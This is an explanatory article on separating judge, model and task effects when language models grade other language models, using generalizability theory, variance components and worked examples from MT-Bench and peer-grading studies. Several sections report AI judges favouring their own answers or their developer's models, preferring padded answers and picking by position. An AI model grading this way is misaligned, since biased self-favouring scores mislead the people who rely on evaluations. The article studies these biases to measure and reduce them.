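# Separating judge, model and task effects when language models grade other language models

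## What a score given by a language model is made of

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write answers to prompts. Developers compare models by giving them tasks and grading their answers. They can grade multiple-choice questions with an answer key, but no such key exists for a summary, an essay or a reply to an anxious patient. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use a second language model to grade this kind of writing, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model is the judge, the model it grades is the candidate model, and the question or scenario given to the candidate model is the task.

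An early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This figure is an average over many verdicts, so it doesn't show what makes up any particular score.

### Single scores and pairwise choices

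A judge can read one answer and give it a number, or read two answers to the same task and pick the better one (or declare a tie). Evaluators can also put a reference solution in the judge's prompt, which helps when the judge might not know the right answer. In a small test on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times in 20 without a reference and 3 times in 20 with one.

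Single scores suit uses where the number matters in its own right. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling (producing the scores on which developers train a model), rubric-based grading and feedback to students among such uses. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points attached. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that *Medmarks* (2026) describes, has a rubric for every conversation, and a judge checks each answer against it. A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 distinct criteria in all. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) note in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that rubrics have also drawn interest as a way to train models in fields where answers cannot be checked automatically.

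Pairwise choices suit rankings and the collection of preferences. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, reports an experiment in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the intended order of the answers almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. The review still concludes that the pairwise method, as people use it today, fits leaderboards better than exams. An exam candidate needs to know whether an answer passes, which a comparison with another answer does not show. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of models, but comparing every model with the same baseline avoids this. In a procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of an older model, twice per prompt with the order swapped. Each win counted as 10, each tie as 5 and each loss as 0, with clear wins and losses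 counted three times.

Readers then treat small differences between scores as meaningful. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a typical case, in which developers call their method better because it scores 7.4 instead of 7.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The choice of judge can change a score by far more than that. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded one another on MT-Bench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.91 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 9.62 with Gemini 3 Flash.

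### One score taken apart

An invented example shows where such differences come from. Two judges each grade two candidate models from 1 to 10 on two tasks, a summary and a mathematical proof.

| Invented scores | Judge 1, summary | Judge 1, proof | Judge 2, summary | Judge 2, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The lowest score is the 2 that Judge 1 gave to Model B's proof. This score alone doesn't show that the proof is bad, because Judge 2 gave the same text a 6 and several things besides the proof affected Judge 1's score.

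The mean of all eight scores is 6.25. Judge 1's four scores average 5.25, which is 1.00 below that mean, so Judge 1's effect is −1.00. Model B's scores average 5.50, an effect of −0.75, and scores on the proofs average 5.25, an effect of −1.00.

An interaction is what a combination of two things adds beyond their separate effects. Judge 1's scores for Model B average 4.00, but the overall mean, the judge effect and the model effect add up to 6.25 − 1.00 − 0.75 = 4.50. The difference of −0.50 is the model-by-judge interaction. The same arithmetic gives interactions of −0.50 for Model B on proofs and −0.25 for Judge 1 on proofs. The overall mean, the separate effects and the interactions add up to 2.25, which leaves a remainder of −0.25.

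| Part of the score | Amount | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 6.25 | where scores sit on the scale |
| Judge | −1.00 | Judge 1 is a harsh judge |
| Model | −0.75 | Model B is the weaker model, Model A the stronger |
| Task | −1.00 | the proof is a hard task |
| Model × task | −0.50 | Model A is especially good at proofs, Model B especially poor |
| Model × judge | −0.50 | Judge 1 favours Model A, or Judge 2 favours Model B |
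| Judge × task | −0.25 | Judge 1 is harsher still on proofs |
| Remainder | −0.25 | whatever is left |
| Score | 2.00 | |

Written as a formula, the additive account of a score is:

score = overall mean + judge + model + task + (model × task) + (model × judge) + (judge × task) + remainder

All the effects are relative to the other entries in the table. Judge 1 is harsh compared with Judge 2, but could look ordinary if the table included a third judge stricter than both. The model-by-judge line can be read in two ways for the same reason. Judge 1 puts Model A ahead by 2.5 points on average and Judge 2 puts it ahead by 0.5. The calculation takes the midpoint, 1.5, and cannot show which judge is nearer the truth.

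The remainder is also a mixture. Part of it may be a real three-way effect (Judge 1 marks down the way Model B in particular writes proofs), and part may be chance, because a judge does not always give the same answer the same score twice. With one score in each cell, nobody can separate the two, so Anand collected every judgment three times.

Real judges show the same patterns. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations. This is a judge-by-task interaction in which the tasks are whole benchmarks. The data also show a model-by-judge interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, as a judge, ranked its own answers tied for first, while the other four judges all ranked them last. Self-preference may be the cause, but Qwen may also barely distinguish good answers from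 bad ones, since its average scores for all five candidate models fell between 7.87 and 8.02.

A judge's general harshness affects its scores but cancels out in pairwise choices, because the same judge compares both answers. Pairwise choices still reflect any bias toward one model's answers, and they are also affected by the order of presentation. Anand found that a candidate model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

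Educational testing has long had to deal with essays and practical exams in which the mark depends on the examiner as well as the student. Classical test theory treats a mark as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Brennan treated at book length in 2001, divides the error by source. NCME's teaching module *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* includes the example of a clinical exam in which the same two experts rated every student at each of five stations. In this theory, a facet is a condition of measurement that can vary, such as rater or task. The students are the object of measurement, and a student's universe score is the average that student would get over all the raters and tasks the examiner would accept as interchangeable.

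When a language model does the grading, the judge takes the rater's place, and the student's counterpart depends on the question being asked. Anand treats the candidate model as the student, because a benchmark exists to tell models apart. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, mostly gives that role to the single graded item, which suits the question of how much a label or an overall rate depends on the grading setup.

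### What more tasks average out, and what they leave

Adding tasks, the usual response to an unreliable score, reduces only some of the errors in it. Suppose Judge 1 alone grades Model B on 2,000 tasks instead of two. The tasks will vary in how hard they are, how well they suit Model B and how much extra severity they bring out in Judge 1. These effects change from task to task, so they largely cancel over many tasks. Judge 1's general harshness takes one point off every score, and its additional harshness toward Model B takes off another half point. Both deductions are the same on every task, so they remain in the average.

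The theory expresses this in variances. Write σ² for the variance component of a source, meaning how much that source makes single scores vary. If one judge, drawn from a pool of possible judges, grades a candidate model on n tasks, the error variance of the model's average score is:

σ²(judge) + σ²(model × judge) + [σ²(task) + σ²(model × task) + σ²(judge × task) + σ²(remainder)] ÷ n

Only the part in square brackets gets smaller as n grows. A larger n also helps only if the tasks are a fair sample of the kind of work in question, since 2,000 proofs provide little evidence about summaries.

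The size of the effect is easy to see in the figures of Zhu and colleagues for Qwen 2.5 7B as a candidate model on MT-Bench. For a single score, the variance between tasks was 1.530 and the variance between judges 0.947, so tasks looked like the bigger problem. Averaging over 80 tasks cuts the first figure to about 0.019. The second stays at 0.947 as long as one judge does the grading. (Because they analysed each candidate model separately, their judge figure combines general harshness with the judge's treatment of that particular model.)

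How much this matters depends on how the score is used. When the same judge compares two models on the same tasks, its general harshness cancels out, but the model-by-judge interaction remains. In the invented table, Model A leads by 2.5 points or 0.5 depending on the judge, and more tasks would only make each of those two figures more precise. When the score is used to decide whether a model clears a fixed bar, say 7 out of 10, all of the judge's harshness remains in the score.

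An error bar that accounts only for the number of tasks therefore becomes more misleading as the test gets longer, because it narrows around a score that the choice of judge has shifted. In Messing's simulations, the share of these 95% intervals that contained the correct value fell as the number of items rose.

Scores from a language model judge contain both random noise and systematic judge effects. Noise changes from one grading to the next, so repeating the grading reduces it, while a systematic effect recurs each time the same judge does the grading. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that when one judge scored the same sample ten times, the standard deviation of its scores was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the quality it was grading. Across three different judges, the standard deviation was between 0.100 and 0.221, two to four times as large, so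 most of the disagreement was not chance. The spread alone does not show whether some judges are harsher overall or whether they disagree about particular answers, but at least on faithfulness to the source text there was a steady gap, with one judge averaging 0.898 and another 0.823.

Adding judges reduces the judge's effect, as adding tasks reduces the task's, because individual severities and preferences begin to cancel. However, only the differences between judges cancel. Zhu and colleagues define each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average, and they point out that any bias shared by the whole panel ends up in the candidate model's mean. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes the same point about agreement, since two judges can agree closely because they share a bias.

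### Where style enters the score

Shared bias matters most with writing style. A test's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences in score that comes from something else. If a reading test is printed in small type, for example, the differences due to eyesight are construct-irrelevant. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of language models that may score higher on some mathematics questions because they are better at handling formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, without being better at mathematics.

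Whether style is irrelevant depends on what the score is meant to measure. HealthBench's criteria cover completeness and the quality of communication, so a reply that is fuller or clearer, rather than merely padded, earns some of its points fairly. To test the effect of padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. The models are old and the sample is small, but the results suggest that a panel of Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 would have shared a preference for padding, while a panel that included GPT-4 would not.

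Where the effect of style appears in the decomposition depends on whether the judges share a preference for it. In the invented table, suppose that Model A writes in bullet points, Model B does not, and bullet points have nothing to do with quality on either task. Suppose first that both judges add a point for them. Without that point, Model A's scores would be 6 and 5 from Judge 1 and 7 and 6 from Judge 2, and its lead over Model B would be 0.5 instead of 1.5, so two thirds of the lead comes from formatting. The extra point raises all of Model A's scores equally, so it doesn't change any of the interactions. It is included entirely in the model effect, together with whatever real advantage Model A has.

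Now suppose that only Judge 1 adds the point. Model A's actual lead is 2.5 under Judge 1 and 0.5 under Judge 2. Without the point, its lead under Judge 1 would be 1.5, and the model-by-judge interaction would be half as large. Here the analyst can see that the judges disagree and investigate why. But removing the point would also lower the lead averaged over both judges, from 1.5 to 1.0, because the model effect includes the average of the judges' tastes. Only their departures from that average appear as interaction.

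## Choosing who grades what, so that the effects can be told apart

The arithmetic on the invented table worked because both judges graded both models on both tasks. Many evaluations skip some of these combinations, and an analyst cannot use statistics to recover the missing comparisons. The grading plan therefore determines which effects the analyst can estimate.

### From one judge to a full crossing

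Sending every answer to the same judge costs the least, but it hides any tendency of that judge to favor or penalize particular models, because there is no other judge to compare with. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a single judge can be. Three models answered questions from simulated patients, and three judges each checked, among other things, whether an answer advised the patient to seek medical care. On one model's answers, the judge OLMo-2 marked this advice as present more often when the patient's message lacked detail than when it was detailed. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern on the same answers, and both differences were statistically significant. A team with only one of these judges would have confidently reported only that judge's result. The judges were small models that agreed little beyond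 chance (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.118, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so stronger judges may contradict each other less often.

Giving each model its own judge is worse. This happens whenever someone compares scores from two reports that used different judges. Models are then nested in judges, meaning that each model has only one judge. Suppose that in the invented table Judge 1 grades only Model A and Judge 2 grades only Model B. Model A averages 6.5 and Model B 7.0, so Model B looks better, although each judge scores Model A higher when grading both. With the judges swapped, Model A leads by 3.5 points. Model A's lead averaged over both judges is 1.5 points. The first assignment subtracts the two-point difference in severity between the judges from that lead, and the swapped assignment adds it. Using more tasks cannot fix this, because the judge changes whenever the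 model does.

In a full crossing, every judge grades every model's answer to every task. The judges must grade the same texts, because if each judge received freshly written answers, differences between judges would be mixed up with differences between answers. A full crossing lets the analyst estimate the effects of model, judge and task and the interaction between each pair, but the number of gradings is the number of judges times the number of models times the number of tasks.

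### Fewer gradings, still connected

A sparse design, which fills only some of the cells, still allows comparisons if it is connected, meaning that a chain of shared models links every judge to every other. Suppose Judges 1 and 2 grade only Models A and B, Judges 3 and 4 grade only Models C and D, and the second group's scores are a point higher. Models C and D may be better, or Judges 3 and 4 may be more lenient, and the scores can't distinguish between the two. If Judge 2 also grades Model C, the groups are connected, but the comparison between them depends entirely on that one link. If Judge 2 scores Model C unusually high for reasons specific to that pair, the estimates for the whole second group shift, so it is safer to have several links.

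Zhu and colleagues propose a rotation, in which the evaluator shuffles the tasks and assigns the judges in turn. With one grading per task, this takes no more gradings than using a single judge, and the judges' average severities cancel, at least relative to the panel. They tested it by resampling their fully crossed MT-Bench data, with five gradings per question. A single judge, drawn at random, put a different model first than the full panel did in 51.3% of the samples. The figure was 32.8% when they drew a judge at random for each grading, 27.2% when all five judges graded one answer, and 20.0% with the rotation. The rotation did better than having all five judges grade one answer because it spread the same five gradings over five different answers.

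The tasks need to be shuffled before judges are assigned in rotation, because in a benchmark sorted by topic, rotation could give one judge all the questions of one kind. Rotation is more useful for producing a fair average than for explaining it, because if only one judge grades a given task, nobody can tell whether the task is hard or that judge is unusually harsh on it.

### When every model also judges

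In a round robin, the candidate models grade one another. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) ran one with 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers*. Each model wrote 35 questions, 420 in all. Every model answered all the questions, then scored all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 10. Answering took about 35 minutes, and judging, which the researchers repeated under three conditions, took 9.4 hours.

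The study uses two averages. If s(i, j, q) is the score that judge i gives to model j's answer to question q, then:

peer score of model j = average of s(i, j, q) over all questions and all judges except j

generosity of judge i = average of s(i, j, q) over all questions and all models except i

The peer score leaves out self-grades, and results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers, support this choice. Peer scores there correlated with accuracy at 0.904, and self-scores at only 0.538.

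Leaving out self-grades also means that each model is graded by a different panel. If one of the 12 judges is a point harsher than average, the 11 judges that grade its answers are about 0.09 points more lenient than the full panel. This effect is small here, and no model moved by more than one rank when the authors adjusted for each judge's severity. The effect would be larger in a round robin of four or five models.

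The self–peer gap is the score a model gives itself minus its peer score. It was positive for most of the 12 models. Margalit and colleagues state that the gap does not separate three possible causes: a model may recognise its own text, like a style that it happens to write in, or be a lenient judge. Suppose a model gives its own answers 8.5 and its peers give them 8.0. If that model also scores everyone else's answers half a point higher than the other judges do, leniency accounts for the whole gap. Round-robin data allow this check because they include the judge's scores for other models. Separating recognition from a liking for the style takes further evidence, such as how the judge scores other models that write in a similar way.

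| Design | What an analyst can estimate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for all models | Differences between models as this judge scores them | Each model's quality and this judge's taste for it |
| A different judge for each model | Differences between tasks within each model–judge pair | Model and judge, completely |
| Full crossing | Model, judge, task and the interaction of each pair | Quality and any taste that all the judges share |
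| Sparse but connected | Average levels of models and judges, if interactions are small | Interactions in combinations that few or no gradings cover |
| Round robin with self-grades | The same as a full crossing, and each model's self–peer gap | The causes of that gap; self and developer, if each developer has one model |

### Names, order and developers

Margalit and colleagues measured the effect of a model's name by comparing its peer scores in two of their three judging conditions. In the main condition, judges saw the answers in random order without names. In the other, the order was still random but the names were visible. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Hiding names blinds judges only partially, because a judge may still recognise a model by its style.

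The remaining condition hid the names but kept the answers in a fixed order. The model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than in the main condition. Since each slot always held the same model, the increase could come from being first or from something particular to that model. Moving every model through every slot would have separated these two explanations.

In pairwise grading, evaluators can present each pair in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four judges and found that the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. Chance alone would not explain this, because if a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. One judge, Gemma 2, reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, which is what happens when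 a judge mostly picks whichever answer comes first. Counting a reversed pair as a tie removes the effect of position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on that pair.

Order can also affect single scores if the judge grades several answers in one call. The judges in *Agents-as-Peers* read all the answers to a question together, and their prompt asked for at least three different scores when there were three or more answers of differing quality, so an answer's score could depend on which other answers it appeared with. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) treats scores given in sequence as dependent on one another and recommends shuffling the answers within each batch. For leaderboards, it also suggests a Williams square, a set of orders in which each answer directly follows every other answer equally often.

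A panel needs at least two models from the same developer to separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for its developer's models in general. Zhu and colleagues' panel had one model from each of five developers, so a judge could grade a model from its own developer only by grading itself. The candidates' average scores have the same problem, since a strength of one model looks the same as a strength of everything its developer makes. *Agents-as-Peers* included two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but only one from each of its six other developers, so its data could separate model effects from developer effects for at most three developers.

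*Play Favorites* (2025) estimates the two preferences as separate terms. GPT and Claude judges tended to score other models from their own family higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Two developers are still too few to show which judges are biased. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models rank anonymous, randomly ordered answers, including their own. Of the 36 judge–candidate combinations, 6 pair a model with itself, 12 pair different models from the same developer and 18 pair models from different developers. This is enough to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for those of other models from the same developer. But if the two groups of judges disagree about which developer's models are better, either group could be the one favouring its own developer, as with the two judges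 in the invented table.

Awuni and colleagues used four model families with two sizes of model in each, and no judge graded its own output. They tested whether a family's answers won more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges. All four families' answers did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge did not favour its own, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest.

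### New answers and repeated gradings

An evaluator can repeat a measurement by asking the candidate model for a new answer to the same task, which shows how much the model's answers vary between attempts. The evaluator can also ask the judge to grade the same answer again, which shows how much the judge's scores for that answer vary.

Suppose Model B writes two proofs for the same task and Judge 1 grades each twice, giving the first proof 2 and 3 and the second 5 and 6. The one-point difference between gradings of the same proof is judge noise, with a variance of 0.5. The proofs' average grades are 2.5 and 5.5, which have a variance of 4.5. Averaging two gradings leaves 0.25 of judge noise in that figure, so the variance between answers is 4.25. If Judge 1 had graded each proof only once, judge noise could not have been separated from the variance between answers. Even the 4.25 may partly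 reflect how Judge 1 in particular grades these two proofs, and only a second judge's grades could show whether the difference holds across judges.

Zhu and colleagues collected ten new answers per MT-Bench question from each model, and each of the five judges graded every answer once. When all the judges prefer one of a model's answers to another answer it gave to the same question, the difference lies in the answers. The variance from such differences was 0.266 for Qwen 2.5 7B and was estimated at zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so repeated attempts by those two models would add little information. Qwen's remaining variance was much larger, at 1.486, and mixes judge noise with the judges' differing reactions to particular questions and answers.

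Anand's repeated gradings can separate those two, but his analysis has no term for variation between a model's answers to the same task. If a model happens to write one unusually poor answer, it looks like a weakness on that task.

Repeating a grading is informative only if the judge can give a different score. Many evaluators set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The judge will then usually repeat its first score, even if a slightly different prompt would have changed it. Other settings also affect how much the scores vary. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), letting the judge Gemma 4 reason for up to 1,024 tokens before its verdict increased the variation between repeated calls.

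### Prompt wording as a facet

The wording of the judge's instructions is also a facet. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varied the prompt, the rating scale and the judge together. On a task where judges classified answers as right or wrong, detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching the judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points. Overall accuracy rarely changed much, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change in leniency.

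To treat wording as a facet, the evaluator writes several versions of the prompt and has every judge use each version on the same answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* does this for pairwise verdicts, crossing 40 items with 48 prompts, both orders of presentation and four repeats for each of two judges. This design can separate the effect of wording from order effects and chance variation.

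The largest of these studies, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), has over a million scores and combines four judges with nine prompting strategies in 27 languages. The strategies included asking the judge to reason step by step, giving it example gradings, and translating its instructions into the language of the answer. The judges scored translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5. Most of these texts were reference answers written by people, so that differences in score would come from the grading setup.

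The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%. A strategy's effect therefore depended heavily on the judge using it. Translated instructions raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma's average may have risen partly because it started low. Under the plain English prompt, Gemma gave far lower scores than the other judges on three of the four kinds of work.

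Not every strategy was used for every kind of work, so the overall percentages partly mix the effects of the two. Within single kinds of work, the interaction was often much larger, at 24.7% for question answering and 29.7% for mathematics. For translation, the judge's share was only 0.6%, but it rose to 4.8%, and the interaction to 11.4%, when the authors left out the one dataset of machine translations. Those translations varied in quality between languages, which added variation unrelated to the judge. Most of the data also uses human references in place of candidate models, so the study cannot show whether a particular wording favours one model over another. Testing this would require crossing the wordings with the candidate models as well.

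### The columns of a score table

All these comparisons require a table with one row for each grading, because the separate scores can't be recovered from averages. Failed gradings need rows too, because dropping them will bias the comparison if one judge fails more often on one model's answers. In *Agents-as-Peers*, only 257 of the 420 questions had a complete set of scores, so even a design planned as fully crossed can have gaps.

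Besides a number, each task needs a record of its duplicates and of the model that wrote it. Margalit and colleagues found that their 420 questions contained only 346 distinct tasks, because different models had written the same puzzles and trivia. Treating the copies as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. A question's author can also affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions than on the others, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower on its own.

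| Column | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Task, its type and its author, with near-copies marked | To separate task effects and avoid counting one task several times |
| Candidate model, exact version and developer | To separate a model's effect from its developer's |
| Answer number and full text | To identify new answers and to measure style later |
| Judge, exact version and developer | To estimate severity and to find self-grades and same-developer grades |
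| Grading number | To tell a repeated grading from a new answer |
| Prompt wording and rating scale | To estimate the effect of the instructions |
| Judge settings and date | To detect changes in temperature, reasoning or the hosted model |
| Names shown or hidden | To estimate the effect of a model's name |
| Call number, position, and the other answers in the call | To estimate effects of order and of neighbouring answers |
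| Raw score or verdict, including ties and failures | To keep the original scale and see where data are missing |

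## Estimating the variance components, with a worked example

The effects in a score table describe the judges, tasks and models that happen to be in it. A variance component describes the larger pool they come from, for instance how much scores would vary if the evaluator kept drawing new judges. To get from effects to components, the analyst treats every effect in the additive account of a score as a random draw from a distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of its own. If the draws are independent, the variances add up:

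σ²(score) = σ²(model) + σ²(task) + σ²(judge) + σ²(model × task) + σ²(model × judge) + σ²(judge × task) + σ²(remainder)

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the same seven terms for models, items and raters. Anand has an eighth because he repeated the gradings, which lets him separate judge noise from the rest of the remainder. At first, the service he used to access the judges returned exact copies of stored responses for 99.8% of the repeats. Analyzing those copies would have given an estimate of zero for judge noise. He could detect the problem because he had logged an identifier for every response.

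### Mean squares and what to subtract from them

The analyst calculates the variance estimates from mean squares, one for each source of variation. To get a mean square, the analyst squares the source's effect on each score, adds up the squares over the whole table and divides by the source's degrees of freedom, the number of its effects that can vary independently. With M models, T tasks and J judges, the models have M − 1 degrees of freedom, because their effects must add up to zero. The model-by-judge interaction has (M − 1)(J − 1), and the remainder has (M − 1)(T − 1)(J − 1).

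In the invented table of two models, two tasks and two judges, every source has one degree of freedom. The model effect is +0.75 in four scores and −0.75 in the other four, so its mean square is 8 × 0.75² = 4.5.

This figure overstates the differences between models. Even two equally good models would have different averages, because each has its own luck with the tasks and the judges. The mean square that one should expect is:

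expected MS(model) = σ²(remainder) + J × σ²(model × task) + T × σ²(model × judge) + T × J × σ²(model)

The formula has to subtract the first three terms. The mean square for model × task contains the first and second, and the mean square for model × judge contains the first and third. Subtracting both removes the first term, the remainder, twice, so the formula adds it back once. The formulas for the other components follow the same logic.

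| Source | Mean square | Estimate of the component | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.5 | [MS(model) − MS(model × task) − MS(model × judge) + MS(remainder)] ÷ (T × J) | 0.25 |
| Task | 8.0 | [MS(task) − MS(model × task) − MS(judge × task) + MS(remainder)] ÷ (M × J) | 1.50 |
| Judge | 8.0 | [MS(judge) − MS(model × judge) − MS(judge × task) + MS(remainder)] ÷ (M × T) | 1.50 |
| Model × task | 2.0 | [MS(model × task) − MS(remainder)] ÷ J | 0.75 |
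| Model × judge | 2.0 | [MS(model × judge) − MS(remainder)] ÷ T | 0.75 |
| Judge × task | 0.5 | [MS(judge × task) − MS(remainder)] ÷ M | 0.00 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | MS(remainder) | 0.50 |

Eight scores are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how a variance component differs from η² (eta squared), another common measure of a source's share of the variation. η² is the source's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. For the model, η² is 4.5 ÷ 25.5, or 18%, while the variance component is only 0.25 ÷ 5.25, or 5% of the total. η² is higher because it includes all of the difference between the models' averages, even the part due to the particular two tasks and two judges used. It correctly describes these eight scores, but it can't be used to predict results with other tasks or more judges.

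### The two coefficients

Generalizability theory condenses the components into two coefficients, one for ranking models and one for judging a model's absolute level. Suppose each model's result is its average over T tasks and J judges. The errors that can change the order of the models are those that affect some models more than others:

relative error variance = σ²(model × task) ÷ T + σ²(model × judge) ÷ J + σ²(remainder) ÷ (T × J)

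When the level matters, hard tasks and harsh judges count as errors too:

absolute error variance = relative error variance + σ²(task) ÷ T + σ²(judge) ÷ J + σ²(judge × task) ÷ (T × J)

The coefficients compare the variance between models with each kind of error:

generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) = σ²(model) ÷ [σ²(model) + relative error variance]

dependability coefficient (Φ) = σ²(model) ÷ [σ²(model) + absolute error variance]

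The generalizability coefficient and Φ both run from 0 to 1, and Φ is never larger than the generalizability coefficient. NCME explains the generalizability coefficient as the expected squared correlation between observed averages and universe scores. Anand uses 0.8 as the conventional threshold for a reliable ranking. The invented table, with two tasks and two judges, gives a generalizability coefficient of only 0.22 and a Φ of only 0.10.

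### Five models that graded one another

Zhu and colleagues published enough data to do the same calculation on real scores. On MT-Bench, their five judges used the benchmark's official prompt, scored each of the two turns from 1 to 10 and averaged the two scores. Each candidate model answered each of the 80 questions ten times, which produced 4,000 scores per model and 20,000 in all.

The 5×5 table gives the mean score for each pair of candidate model and judge. GPT-5.2 gave itself a mean of 8.67 and gave Qwen 2.5 7B a mean of 6.10. Qwen gave GPT-5.2 a mean of 7.91 and itself 8.02. GPT-5.2's lead of 2.57 points under its own judging becomes a deficit of 0.11 under Qwen's.

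This decomposition is calculated from the published means; Zhu and colleagues don't report it. Each cell averages over the questions, so only models and judges remain as separate sources of variation. The grand mean is 8.21.

| Candidate model | Mean over five judges | Distance from the grand mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | +0.54 | 0.287 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | +0.51 | 0.256 |
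| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | +0.40 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | −0.35 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | −1.08 | 1.175 |

The squared distances of the model means from the overall mean add up to 2.00. Each model mean covers five cells, so the sum of squares for models is 10.0, and dividing by four degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 2.50. The same calculation for the judges gives a mean square of 2.02. The residual variation, which neither the model nor the judge explains, has a mean square of 0.326 with 16 degrees of freedom.

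The estimators are simpler with only two sources of variance. The model component is (2.50 − 0.326) ÷ 5 = 0.435, the judge component is (2.02 − 0.326) ÷ 5 = 0.339, and the remainder is 0.326.

| Source | Sum of squares | Mean square | Component | Share of the components | η² | Rough 95% interval for the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.435 | 40% | 43% | 0.11 to 4.1 |
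| Judge | 8.08 | 2.02 | 0.339 | 31% | 35% | 0.08 to 3.3 |
| Remainder | 5.22 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 30% | 22% | 0.18 to 0.76 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The remainder is almost entirely model-by-judge interaction, which still combines favouritism with differences in scale use, because averaging over 80 questions removes most of the other variance. The largest residual variance that Zhu and colleagues report for single scores is 1.486, and dividing a variance of that size by 80 gives less than 0.02. η² gives the remainder a smaller share because part of the interaction ends up in the model and judge averages.

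For one judge and these 80 questions, the generalizability coefficient is 0.435 ÷ (0.435 + 0.326) = 0.57, and Φ is 0.40. A single judge from such a pool would therefore rank these models rather unreliably and estimate their absolute scores even less reliably. Averaging over five judges divides the last two components by five and raises the coefficients to 0.87 and 0.77.

### How uncertain the components are

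The intervals in the table are wide because five judges are a small sample, however many answers they grade. If judges' severities follow a normal distribution, the sum of squares for judges divided by its expected mean square follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. The middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14, so the 95% interval for the expected mean square runs from 8.08 ÷ 11.14 = 0.73 to 8.08 ÷ 0.484 = 16.7. Subtracting the remainder of 0.326 from each limit and dividing by five gives a 95% interval of 0.08 to 3.3 for the judge variance.

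The upper limit is about 40 times the lower one. In standard deviations, judges drawn from this pool might typically differ from the average by as little as 0.3 points or as much as 1.8. Narrowing the interval would take more judges, not more questions. If 20 judges had produced the same mean square, the interval for the variance would run from 0.17 to 0.80.

The data show clearly that these judges differ in severity. The judge mean square is 6.2 times the remainder mean square, and a ratio that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the judges were equally severe. But the data give only a rough idea of how much judges in general differ.

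The model component is just as uncertain, and it also depends on which models are included. Llama and Qwen, the two weakest, contribute 1.30 of the 2.00 in squared distances. An evaluator ranking only the top three would find far less variance between models, and the 40% share would no longer apply.

Anand had the same difficulty with a much larger study. He scored 42 systems, which leaves 41 degrees of freedom for the differences between them, and his 95% interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate. Even 41 probably overstates the amount of independent information, since the 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and versions of the same model are unlikely to be independent. His interval for the smallest difference a benchmark can detect was only about ±7%, because that quantity depends on the error components and not on how far apart the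 systems are. He therefore treats the detectable difference as his main result.

### Judges as a sample or as the whole panel

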